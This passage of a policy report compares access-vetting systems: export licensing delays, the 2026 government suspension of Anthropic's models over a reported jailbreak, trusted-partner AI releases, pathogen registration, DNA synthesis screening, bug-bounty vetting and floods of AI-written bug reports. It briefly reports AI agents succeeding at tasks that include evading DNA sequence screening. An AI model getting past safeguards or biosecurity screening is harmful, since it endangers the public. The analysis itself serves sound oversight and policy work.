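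Poor information systems also cause delay. BIS keeps some of its reports on foreign buyers on a classified site that only a few staff at the other departments can open. Officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying an application just to trigger the dispute process, in which everyone receives the full file. Neither more reviewers nor a clearer policy on China would fix that.

CSIS concluded that the problems were mainly administrative and recommended hiring more licensing officers and letting career staff decide routine cases. Some of its evidence fits that conclusion, since firms without China as a main market still reported a median of 135 days. The extra 75 days for firms that did have China as a main market may reflect deliberate holds, harder cases or both. With seven firms in one group and 20 in the other, the survey is too small to distinguish these explanations.

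### Sales lost to foreign suppliers

These surveys come closest to measuring how many users leave when approval is slow. In the CSIS survey, 54% of firms said they had lost business or contracts because of licensing delays, and a similar share said they had lost customers to foreign competitors. Most firms familiar with licensing in allied countries said decisions there took 60 days or less. In the council's survey, 73% of firms had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 55% to other foreign suppliers.

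The council's percentages on losses are all multiples of one-eleventh, which suggests that only 11 companies may have answered those questions. If so, 73% means eight companies. Both surveys rely on firms to explain their own losses, and a customer in China may have switched suppliers because of tariffs or its government's preference for Chinese products.

The value of the delayed exports is also uncertain. Of the firms that gave CSIS a figure, 76% reported more than $10 million in delayed exports. One reported $6.5 billion, about three-quarters of the value of everything American companies shipped under BIS licenses in fiscal 2023. CSIS considers that figure an extreme outlier and could not verify it.

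When a control is meant to keep advanced chips from Huawei, the government has accepted that exporters will lose sales. But a lost sale achieves nothing if the buyer gets an equally good product elsewhere, or if BIS would eventually have approved the sale. In the council's survey, 82% of firms said their pending licenses covered items with comparable foreign alternatives. Firms seeking a license have a reason to say this, but their claim resembles the finding that open-weight models can do much of what gated models do.

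Some firms had stopped pursuing certain opportunities because they could not predict how long a license would take. Several others hired law firms with personal connections at BIS just to learn the status of an application, an expense smaller companies may be unable to afford.

AI users can return more easily than these export customers. A factory that installs a rival's equipment may keep it for ten years, whereas an analyst can switch between open-weight and gated models from one day to the next. The export surveys therefore probably overstate how permanently users would leave a slow AI verification program. But they show that some customers leave a slow system even when the American product was their first choice.

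### A bill to count pending cases

In April 2026, Representatives Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a Republican, introduced a bill to speed up licensing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (2026) provides that the commerce secretary "should" decide each application within 90 days. If an application is still undecided after 120 days, the secretary must tell the applicant its status and the reason for the delay. The bill sets no penalty for missing the deadline and does not automatically approve undecided applications, so its deadline adds little to the existing rule.

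The bill's reporting requirements would have a larger effect. Every quarter, BIS would have to give Congress average and median decision times by country and type of item, the number of applications pending for 90 days or more, and the reasons for the delay. The count of pending applications would include the held cases that the present average leaves out. The bill would also require GAO to audit the process and identify its bottlenecks.

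The initial report would show how many applications had only been received, how many a licensing officer had signed off, and how many had been countersigned and validated. Those counts could help distinguish a shortage of reviewers from a political hold. BIS would need more officers if most pending applications were at the first stage, but hiring them would only make the backlog grow faster if most applications already had an officer's signature and were waiting for a senior official.

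In a July letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Kessler and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether reduced staffing explained the longer licensing times and whether they were personally reviewing applications.

### The executive order and the Anthropic shutdown

The government's involvement in access to AI models began with a voluntary plan. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony, reportedly after technology executives objected. He said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

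Under the order, developers can choose to give the government access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release. According to Alston & Bird, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, in consultation with other officials. The government and the developer choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to receive the model early. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* emphasizes that the order creates no licensing requirement and no veto over a launch. Officials had until August 1 to work out the details.

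On June 12, ten days after the signing, the government used compulsory powers instead, directing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department probably did this with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export license, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Officials had regularly sent these letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers, but never one this broad. More than a third of the firms in the US-China Business Council's survey listed the growing use of these letters and similar tools as a problem.

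Anthropic then cut off everyone, including Americans, because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). This is the only point in the episode where vetting capacity clearly mattered. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans while the order lasted. But it would have had to collect identity documents from people who only wanted help with ordinary programming, and foreign defenders would still have lost access.

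The government did not publish the order or its reasons. The Free Press Journal traced the order to the government's review of a report by researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had itself warned that its Mythos models were too risky to distribute widely, and Fable 5 was the version whose safeguards made a public release acceptable. If someone could get past those safeguards, officials had reason to act before they had finished investigating. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's science and technology advisers, said Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

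Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the evidence. The company said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak and that requiring this across the industry would halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and found no risks that other public models do not also pose.

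Access came back in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*), while Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 was more dangerous because it lacked some of Fable's safeguards, but the government cleared it first because its users would be a small group of known defenders and infrastructure companies. Officials were evidently more willing to rely on vetting users than on a model's safeguards.

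On June 30, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license for either model, and access resumed the next day. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Bove (2026) reported that Lutnick publicly said the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy the government.

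### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to about 20 customers. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said that it had limited the launch at the government's request and had told officials who was taking part. News reports described stronger government control. The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that the administration had approved the customers. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the administration approved them one by one, and called this the first American launch of such a model under a government-managed access list.

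OpenAI agreed because it thought this was the quickest route to a general release, which it expected within weeks. But it objected to making the arrangement permanent, writing that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders". By OpenAI's account, the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks, so withholding it would hurt defenders more than attackers. The company conceded that its tests could not cover every way people might combine the model with other tools, and cited this uncertainty as a reason for its own safeguards and phased release.

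In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for information about software flaws that AI models find. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, citing CNBC, reported that the program would also let the White House decide which companies could use new models, and that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would need explicit government approval. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that participation was voluntary. The June 2 order does make participation voluntary, but a company that had watched the government shut off Fable 5 might not feel free to refuse. Sacks, despite criticizing Anthropic, called the progress of the Chinese model Kimi K3 concerning and warned that excessive procedure was how the United States would lose the AI race.

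At a staff meeting in August, officials showed AI companies a framework for carrying out the order, but they did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. Nobody had decided which organizations could be trusted partners or whether foreign governments could qualify. Several officials would conduct the reviews, rather than a single office.

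Companies that wanted to become partners had no clear way to prepare. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America" but reported that outsiders could not learn how the administration chose members. A hospital applying to Anthropic for Red Team Access can at least read the list of documents and start collecting them, but one that wanted to be a trusted partner didn't know whether the government preferred large hospitals, federal contractors or companies that had approached the right official.

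### Reviewing capacity or unsettled criteria

The government had few applicants to review, which suggests that a shortage of reviewers did not cause these delays. It approved about 20 customers for GPT-5.6, and about 200 organizations had access to Mythos through Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Export officials decide more than 120 applications on a typical working day. If the Glasswing cases had been no harder than an average license, officials could have checked whether every member existed, who owned it and what its business was in two days.

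The Anthropic reversal suggests the same thing. It took eighteen days, less than a third of the average time for an export license, and senior people negotiated the settlement directly. Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, met Lutnick and other officials. The dispute was over whether the safeguards were good enough, so more staff would have helped only if they could have tested them faster. Nobody had said in advance what result would be good enough. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concluded that the government had no set process for approving such models.

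Indecision also explains the spring dispute over extending Mythos to 70 more companies better than a backlog does, because the White House objected to the whole expansion rather than to particular applicants. The same applies to the weeks before August 1, when officials were choosing partners under rules they had not finished writing.

A staff shortage may still explain why the criteria are unsettled, but among the people who write rules rather than those who process licenses. BIS has lost many of its experienced policy staff. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg that the cuts reduced its capacity to draft and revise export rules as well as to process licenses. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw and replace a Biden-era rule on the export of AI chips, but by mid-2026 it had neither formally withdrawn the rule nor issued a replacement.

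But politics can also stop a rule that the bureau's staff have finished drafting. In September 2025, BIS published a rule extending restrictions to companies at least half-owned by organizations on its lists. The rule took effect immediately, but BIS suspended it less than two months later as part of trade negotiations with China. A larger policy office could not have prevented the suspension.

Officials have reasons to keep some criteria loose or secret. New models appear every few months with abilities that a fixed rule might not anticipate. The tests that determine which models are covered are classified, and publishing them could show a hostile government what American agencies worry about most. These reasons apply much less to the choice of partners. Publishing a requirement that partners run critical infrastructure, protect their accounts and supervise their staff would reveal nothing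 about the tests and would let a hospital apply before an emergency.

The 30-day review itself may add little delay. Anthropic and OpenAI already spend weeks testing a model before release, and the government can test it at the same time. If the review postponed the release, it would use up about a quarter of a four-month lead over open-weight models, or a seventh of a seven-month lead. Trusted partners would keep their head start because they would have early access. Everyone else would lose that time, including defenders who were never told how to become partners.

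The framework excludes open-weight models and states that it does not restrict them once they are released. Officials could hardly restrict files that anyone may already have copied. A company that fails to become a trusted partner can therefore still use a model such as GLM-5.3, which can write working exploits, without US government approval.

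## Registration for work with dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture, registers laboratories that hold certain pathogens and toxins, including those that cause anthrax and Ebola. The FBI checks everyone who will have access to them. The criteria for this work have been in statute for more than 20 years, whereas officials had no published criteria in 2026 for choosing trusted partners for AI models.

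The rules grew out of a 1995 fraud by Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man trained in microbiology and linked to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations. Harris bought three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. According to Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, the supplier required customers to run an established laboratory, so he faxed false details on forged letterhead and gave his home address. Staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the delivery time and described his planned experiments. Police found the vials unopened in his car. No law barred a private person from owning plague bacteria, so Harris pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Congress ordered controls on transfers of listed agents in 1996. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it extended the controls to possession and use and added the checks on individuals.

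### Registering a laboratory

The list covers organisms and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals, plants or farm products. It includes the pathogens that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague, foot-and-mouth disease and several crop diseases, as well as the poison ricin. About half of the registered organizations hold at least one Tier 1 agent. These agents carry the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and are subject to stricter rules.

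An applicant describes its facility, the agents it wants, the work it plans and the rooms it will use, and it names everyone who will have access. Program staff review the application, inspect the site and issue a certificate once the laboratory meets every requirement. The laboratory must usually renew the certificate every three years. It also needs approval for changes such as a new line of research, and officials approved 960 changes of this kind in 2024. The Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year gives these totals:

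| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organizations at year's end | 230 |
| People with approved access at year's end | 8,902 |
| Approvals granted, new and renewed | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Appeals against refusal | 4, all unsuccessful |
| Inspections | 196 |
| New organizations applying | 3 |
| New organizations approved | 7 |

The Federal Select Agent Program issued all 197 of its inspection reports in 2024 within its target of 30 business days, but new organizations can wait years for approval. One of the seven approved in 2024 had applied in 2019, and four applications from 2022 and 2023 were still undecided at the end of 2024. The program doesn't explain these delays. Some applicants may have caused their own, since a laboratory that is still building its containment rooms can't pass an inspection.

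### The FBI's check on each person

Each person sends the FBI a form and two fingerprint cards. The FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024) lists the records analysts search, including criminal, immigration, military, mental health and terrorism databases and classified FBI files. The analysts look for specific legal bars, including a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful presence in the country, illegal drug use, a dishonourable discharge, and reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture then grants or refuses access.

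The analysts have little discretion, which makes the check simpler than a clearance investigation. Nobody interviews the applicant's neighbours or weighs the applicant's character. But fixed rules can exclude harmless people. For example, marijuana use within the past year disqualifies an applicant even in a state where it is legal. Of the 18 people refused in 2024, seven were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions and three used illegal drugs. None was refused for a suspected link to terrorism.

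From 2003 to July 2024 the FBI completed 88,536 checks and found 500 people ineligible, or about one in 177. As with security clearances, a low refusal rate doesn't show how well the check works.

Official figures on processing time are old. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005) found that the FBI routinely finished assessments within 45 days. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, 2018) reported waits of one to a few months for US citizens, based on interviews with laboratories and companies. Foreign nationals could wait much longer because the records needed for their checks are often unavailable.

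### The backlog of 2003

The FBI's checks began with a backlog. Laboratories had to submit their applications by April 11, 2003, but the FBI had received only 1,108 by then, and 8,612 more arrived over the next seven months. About 41% of the applications lacked information or had unreadable fingerprints. In late October, two weeks before everyone needed approval, the FBI replaced its 18 experienced temporary staff with a permanent team of nine, most of whom needed training. Capacity fell from about 1,200 decisions a month to 500.

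On the November deadline, 3,855 applications were pending. Of these, 908 were incomplete, so adding analysts would not have helped decide them. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture gave people with complete applications provisional access while the FBI caught up, so that important laboratories could keep working. People with incomplete applications had to stop working with the pathogens.

The FBI expected to clear the backlog in about seven months by making 500 decisions a month. That forecast left out new applications, which were arriving at about 260 a month. At that pace, only 240 decisions a month would have gone to the backlog, and clearing it would have taken about 16 months. But the FBI cut the backlog to 401 by June 2004, which implies roughly 700 decisions a month. The team may have sped up because new staff gained experience and applicants sent in missing papers.

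The FBI then kept about 339 cases pending. It received about 8.6 applications a day in late 2004, so Little's law gives an average wait of 39 days, which agrees with the official figure.

### Why a settled population is easier to vet

Demand for these checks hardly changes. The FBI's total averages about 4,200 checks a year, almost exactly the number of approvals in 2024. That is about 350 a month, well within what nine people could handle in 2003. As a result, the process has stayed old-fashioned. In 2024 the FBI still did not accept electronic fingerprints or signatures.

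Much of the vetting work is also predictable. Approval lasts three years, so about a third of the 8,902 approved people, or nearly 3,000, come up for renewal in a typical year, on dates the FBI knows in advance. A company that releases a new AI model has no such schedule and may receive thousands of applications in a week.

Laboratories do some of the vetting themselves. Private individuals cannot apply for access to anthrax on their own, because a registered organization has to name the person and explain the work. An impostor would have to get a job at one of these organizations or build a laboratory that passes inspection, so a faxed order like Harris's would not be enough. Anthropic also relies on employers to vet their staff, but a two-person penetration-testing firm may have no premises worth inspecting.

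The small population has a drawback, though. Morse reported more than 400 registered facilities and 13,171 approved people at the end of 2012. By the end of 2024, the number of people had fallen by about a third and the number of organizations by more than 40%. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organizations withdrew. Some had finished their work, and all three that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, but others left because of the rules.

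### What the rules cost

Dias and colleagues tried to measure the effect in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002 and divided the counts by US research funding. For comparison, they did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the laws don't cover. Morse gives the results, from which the cost per paper follows:

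| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 |

The cost per paper rose 5.7-fold for anthrax and 2.3-fold for Ebola, but also 1.5-fold for *Klebsiella*. If whatever made *Klebsiella* research more expensive affected all three equally, it does not explain the remaining increase of about 3.7-fold for anthrax and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

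The rules may not explain even that remainder. The government greatly increased biodefence funding at the same time, and Morse points out that the study did not account for changes in the kind of research. Animal experiments in high-containment laboratories cost far more per paper than ordinary bench work. Universities were also charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. Morse worked at the CDC and co-chaired the committee that designed the original rules, so he had a stake in the question, but his objections are sound. A comparison with one control organism can't separate the effect of two laws from that of a sudden rise in funding.

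The field grew, with more papers published each year and more institutions taking part. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported that the laws had made research more costly but had not stifled it, while The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* emphasized the lost efficiency. The study supports both descriptions.

The results on collaboration were mixed too. American scientists wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues after 2002. Foreign collaboration declined in one part of anthrax research, but the access rules were probably not the cause, because that part did not involve live, virulent bacteria. Scientists told the researchers in interviews that their partnerships had survived but that sharing samples and visiting laboratories had become slower. Many new authors entered the field and soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some were graduate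 students who changed subject after finishing their degrees.

### Laboratories that gave up

Berger and colleagues interviewed people at universities, companies and public laboratories about the costs of the rules. They describe how vetting and other requirements drove laboratories out of work with dangerous pathogens, but they did not try to measure how common each problem was.

A new employee who is waiting for the FBI to finish its check can enter the regulated rooms only with an approved escort, and so can do little work while drawing a salary. Some laboratories stopped hiring foreigners because they couldn't afford the longer wait. Delays do more harm to work funded by research grants, which set deadlines and limit how much money a laboratory can carry into the next year. Most institutions insist on enrolling visitors in their own vetting program, even if the visitor's home laboratory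 has already vetted them, and several ended or sharply cut their visiting-scientist programs as a result.

For Tier 1 agents, background checks and suitability assessments can cost more than $2,000 per person. Universities could limit the cost by confining the work to a few rooms and a few people. Many public health and veterinary laboratories would have had to vet nearly everyone, because their staff share open spaces and test for many diseases. This was a major reason several of them gave up Tier 1 work or their whole registration. Some drug companies closed their own laboratories and hired approved contractors instead.

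Faster FBI checks would not have kept all of these laboratories from withdrawing, because physical security was another major expense. Maintaining the equipment cost about as much as buying it. The average veterinary diagnostic laboratory was about 40 years old and would have needed extensive building work.

In a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators nonetheless said that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules.

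A laboratory that withdraws from registration must destroy its samples or transfer them to a registered laboratory, so its scientists can't lawfully continue the same work without approval. They can switch to unregulated organisms or move abroad. An attacker with microbiological training can also isolate many of the listed agents from nature, so honest researchers bear most of the burden of registration for those agents.

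### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist who had worked for about 30 years at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins died in 2008, before any trial. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his former colleagues doubted that Ivins was guilty.

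If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person an entry check should approve, with a legitimate job, expertise and a long record. The FBI began checking individuals only in 2003, after the attack, but a search for convictions and terrorist links is poorly suited to detecting an established scientist who decides to do harm.

A complete register also gives investigators a place to start when vetting has failed. During the investigation of the letters, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of laboratories that held the strain used in them. The list was probably incomplete, because only laboratories that had sent or received the agent since April 1997 had been required to register. For an AI company, the equivalent is a record of who had access and what they asked the model to do.

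The conclusion about Ivins led officials to look beyond entry checks. The Pentagon tightened its rules for military laboratories. In 2012 new rules for Tier 1 agents required institutions to assess people's suitability before granting them access and to keep assessing them afterwards. Staff must attend annual briefings on insider threats, and institutions must give them a way to report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. The government also shortened the term of FBI approvals from five years to three. Some institutions added yearly psychiatric reviews. The FBI now receives an automatic notice if police arrest an approved person.

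It is hard to tell whether these measures work. Laboratories reported no thefts in 2024, but they had also reported none between 2004 and 2010, before the new rules. An insider who took a trace of bacteria and grew more elsewhere might leave the inventory unchanged. Officials at several universities also said that their researchers resented the intrusion, and thought this contributed to some decisions to leave the field.

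### DNA suppliers as private gatekeepers

Scientists can order DNA made to a sequence of their choice, so the companies that make it can also control access. According to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, the select agent rules cover synthetic genetic material only if it can produce an infectious listed virus or encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin. Most other orders fall outside the rules. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed since 2009 to compare orders with known dangerous sequences and to check their customers.

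Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, call DNA synthesis a critical control point because it turns a digital design into a physical molecule. They warn that AI can redesign a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the original, which weakens screening by similarity. In one set of tests they describe, every AI agent outperformed the median human expert on tasks that included evading such screening. As sequence screening becomes less reliable, it becomes more important to check who is ordering the DNA.

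Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and flags 1% of them, and a biologist paid $60 an hour spends 90 minutes reviewing each flagged order. The reviews cost $9,000 a month, which is $90 per flagged order but only 90 cents per order overall. A competitor that skips the checks gains little from the money it saves and more from speed, because flagged customers may wait days to prove who they are, and they include vaccine developers and virologists who regularly need such sequences. Approving a customer once for a defined line of research would remove most of these repeated delays.

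A supplier that doesn't screen also weakens the protection that the others provide. Suppose suppliers with 80% of the market screen and stop 90% of the malicious orders they receive. They would stop 72% of attackers who picked a supplier at random, but none of those who knew which suppliers don't screen. The share of the market that screens is therefore a poor measure of protection against well-informed attackers. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory pose the same problem as an open-weight model on a private computer, unless the seller vets the buyer.

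Checks on physical materials and equipment may still work where controls on software fail. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which 61.5% of the AI biology tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, so no developer can restrict them to approved users. But they also cite a trial in which AI models did not significantly improve 153 novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Other researchers dispute how much protection the difficulty of laboratory work provides. Someone who wants to misuse a biological design still needs materials, equipment and skill, and a supplier or laboratory can check who is requesting the materials or equipment. Someone with a working software exploit needs no further supplier, so AI companies have fewer later chances to catch a mistaken approval in cybersecurity than in biology.

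## How bug-bounty and penetration-testing firms vet outsiders

A bug-bounty hunter who writes a working exploit sends it to the owner of the flawed software, who pays for the report and fixes the flaw. Companies have invited strangers to attack their systems on these terms for years, often through platforms such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack. Like the AI companies, these platforms have to decide how far to trust people with the skills of criminals. Many keep vetting costs down by reviewing a stranger's work before investigating the person. In 2026, AI made submissions so easy to produce that reviewers could not keep up.

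### Open programs, invitations and vetted pools

An open program accepts reports from anyone and checks only the reports. Other programs invite people whose earlier reports were good, or reward them with more access. At GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, researchers with three valid reports are eligible for a free year of the top-tier license, according to the company's *HackerOne Process*. The license lets them look for flaws in paid features.

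Customers with sensitive systems want to know more about their testers. In a talk published by the Stanford entrepreneurship program STVP (2024), a member of Synack's founding team recalled asking potential customers and contacts at the National Security Agency whether crowdsourced testing could work. They thought it could, if Synack dealt with the problem of trusting hackers, so the company added identity and background checks.

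Synack now puts applicants through a résumé review, a technical assessment, an identity and background check, a behavioural interview and training. Synack's *Building Trust with a Vetted Team of Security Researchers* puts the historical acceptance rate below 10%. The company's own marketing figure doesn't separate applicants who lacked skill from those Synack distrusted. Synack also keeps a waiting list, so the rate may partly reflect how many testers it needs. Applicants referred by one of its most distinguished members skip the résumé review and get priority on the list. According to an anonymous account on Glassdoor, the technical assessment is a practice network in which candidates must find and write up two or three flaws.

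To join HackerOne's Clear pool, applicants must be at least 18, have earned at least $15,000 in bounties, and have minimum scores for Signal and Impact, which HackerOne calculates from how their past reports turned out. They then photograph themselves and an identity document, and an outside company searches for criminal records. Researchers from countries that forbid such searches can't join the background-checked programs.

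Penetration-testing firms rely more on professional accreditation. CREST, an industry body that began in Britain, accredits firms and certifies individual testers by examination. Testers must renew their certificates every three years. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs a stricter scheme, CHECK, for companies that test government systems. Its testers need both a recognized qualification and a security clearance. Firms and testers pay for the exams and renewals, while a client only has to look up a name, so such credentials also suit Anthropic's reviewers.

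### Hack the Pentagon

The US Defense Department ran its first bug bounty, Hack the Pentagon, in the spring of 2016. Hackers had to pass a background check before they could attack the department's public websites, and its most sensitive systems stayed out of bounds, The Register (2016) reported. The pilot lasted 24 days. Dark Reading's *'Hack The Pentagon' Paid 117 Hackers Who Found Bugs In DoD Websites* gives the results:

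| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| People who registered | 1,410 |
| People who submitted a report | 252 |
| Reports | 1,189 |
| Valid reports | 138 |
| People paid | 117 |

The first report arrived 13 minutes after the contest started. The contract cost $150,000, about half of it in bounties, according to USDS's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The other half, about $53 per registrant, had to cover running the contest and sorting the reports. That figure probably excludes Pentagon staff time.

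Lisa Wiswell of the Defense Digital Service wrote that no registered hacker had intentionally done anything malicious. With 1,410 people registered, that record rules out only a misuse rate above about one in 470, at 95% confidence. An attacker also had little reason to register, because criminals could already reach those websites without permission. The Pentagon's choice of targets limited the harm from a wrong approval, so the result is weak evidence that the background check worked. The department kept using the approach and had run its sixth public bounty by 2018. Hackers found more than 150 valid flaws in 20 days during that bounty, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *Hack the Marine Corps Bug Bounty Challenge Results Released* (2018).

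### Vetting people by their work

More than four in five of the people who registered for the Pentagon's bug bounty never submitted a report. If the department checked everyone who registered, it ran 1,410 checks. Checking only the people whose reports earned money would have required 117.

Open programs can spend little on vetting because a reviewer can test whether a flaw exists without knowing who found it. Someone who lies about their identity and employer can waste only the time it takes to reject a bad report. HackerOne's Clear program builds on the same judgments of reports. By the time someone applies, companies have already examined and paid for that person's reports as part of work they wanted done anyway. HackerOne can reuse the results almost for free and pay for a criminal search only on the few who qualify. Researchers also have a reason to follow the rules, since breaking them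 would mean losing a record that took a lot of work to build.

A capable criminal can still earn $15,000 in bounties from customers and use that record to pass as a legitimate researcher. AI also makes a record easier to build. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said that payouts to researchers rose 26% in the first half of 2026 and that AI was reducing the value of routine findings. An applicant could now use an open-weight model to earn the record needed for access to a gated one. Platforms can raise the threshold or give more weight to complex flaws, which AI finds less reliably, but they would have to keep doing so as models improve.

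Requiring a track record also shuts out newcomers. According to HackerOne's *What Was It Like To Hack the Pentagon?*, nearly 1,200 people who signed up for Hack the Pentagon had never taken part in anything on HackerOne, and the youngest to earn a bounty was 14. Clear's entry rules would have excluded about 85% of registrants.

### Why the method works badly for AI access

An AI company has to decide whether to trust outsiders before seeing their work, because it gives them the dual-use capability itself, while a bounty program gives them permission and money. If a bounty program admits a fraud, a reviewer loses an hour on a worthless report, but if Anthropic admits one to Red Team Access, the model may write a working exploit for a hospital's firewall, and the user has it before any reviewer could look at it.

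An AI company could start new members on less dangerous work and promote them gradually. But if promotion took six months of good conduct, open-weight models might catch up in that time, and many members would reach the higher tier just as a free model became able to do the same job. A patient attacker could also behave well for six months. Reputation is therefore most useful to an AI company when applicants have already earned it elsewhere.

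Some of the platforms' other controls transfer better to AI companies. HackerOne can route testers' traffic through its own gateway, set limits for each researcher and log what they do, according to its *Vetted Cybersecurity Partners*. An AI company could give new members a practice network like Synack's and let them use the model there without taking the exploits out. This would show whether testers have the skills they claim, at little risk. It would not help a tester who soon has to examine a client's real network.

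An AI company can also approve the platform and leave it to vet the people. Synack's *Trusted Access, Human Validation, and the Future of AI Pentesting* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both admitted Synack to their programs, and that its researchers and AI agents use the models. The AI companies then depend on Synack to vet its members and to monitor them after they join.

### The flood of AI-written reports

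Judging the work is manageable only while there is a limited amount of it. The best-documented case of overload is curl, whose security team had seven members in September 2025. The team received three or four reports a week and usually replied within an hour, according to Stenberg (2025), *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. Assessing a report took from hours to several days.

| Period | Reports to curl | What curl did |
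|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 to 4 a week | Handled them privately on HackerOne |
| January 2026 | Many false; under 5% confirmed | Ended its bounty and left HackerOne on February 1 |
| March and April 2026 | Twice the 2025 rate; 15% to 16% confirmed | Returned to HackerOne |
| May 14, 2026 | 18 in 24 hours | Worked through most of them within four days |
| July 2026 | None accepted | Closed the form for a month |
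| Late October 2026 | About 10 a day | Moved low and medium reports into public view |
| Week to November 21, 2026 | 8, none confirmed | Kept the public process |

The early AI-written reports were long, confident and often wrong. Some described functions that did not exist. Before the surge, curl had confirmed more than 15% of the reports it received, according to Linux.org.ru's *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026). Stenberg tried to discourage AI-written reports before ending the bounty. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, he asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning reporters failed because they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

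Verification programs for AI have the same problem, because a model can write a plausible account of someone's security work as easily as a plausible bug report. Their identity checks at least make it harder for a rejected applicant to reapply the next day under another name.

By the spring of 2026, junk reports to curl had nearly stopped, but the total number of reports had doubled. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, saw the same trend. Better reports meant more work, since a reviewer can close obvious nonsense in minutes but may need days to understand a detailed claim about a real oddity in the code. A confirmed flaw also needs a patch, an advisory and a search for when the error first appeared. If each report took half a working day, ten a day would occupy five people full time, and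 curl's reviewers also have to develop the software.

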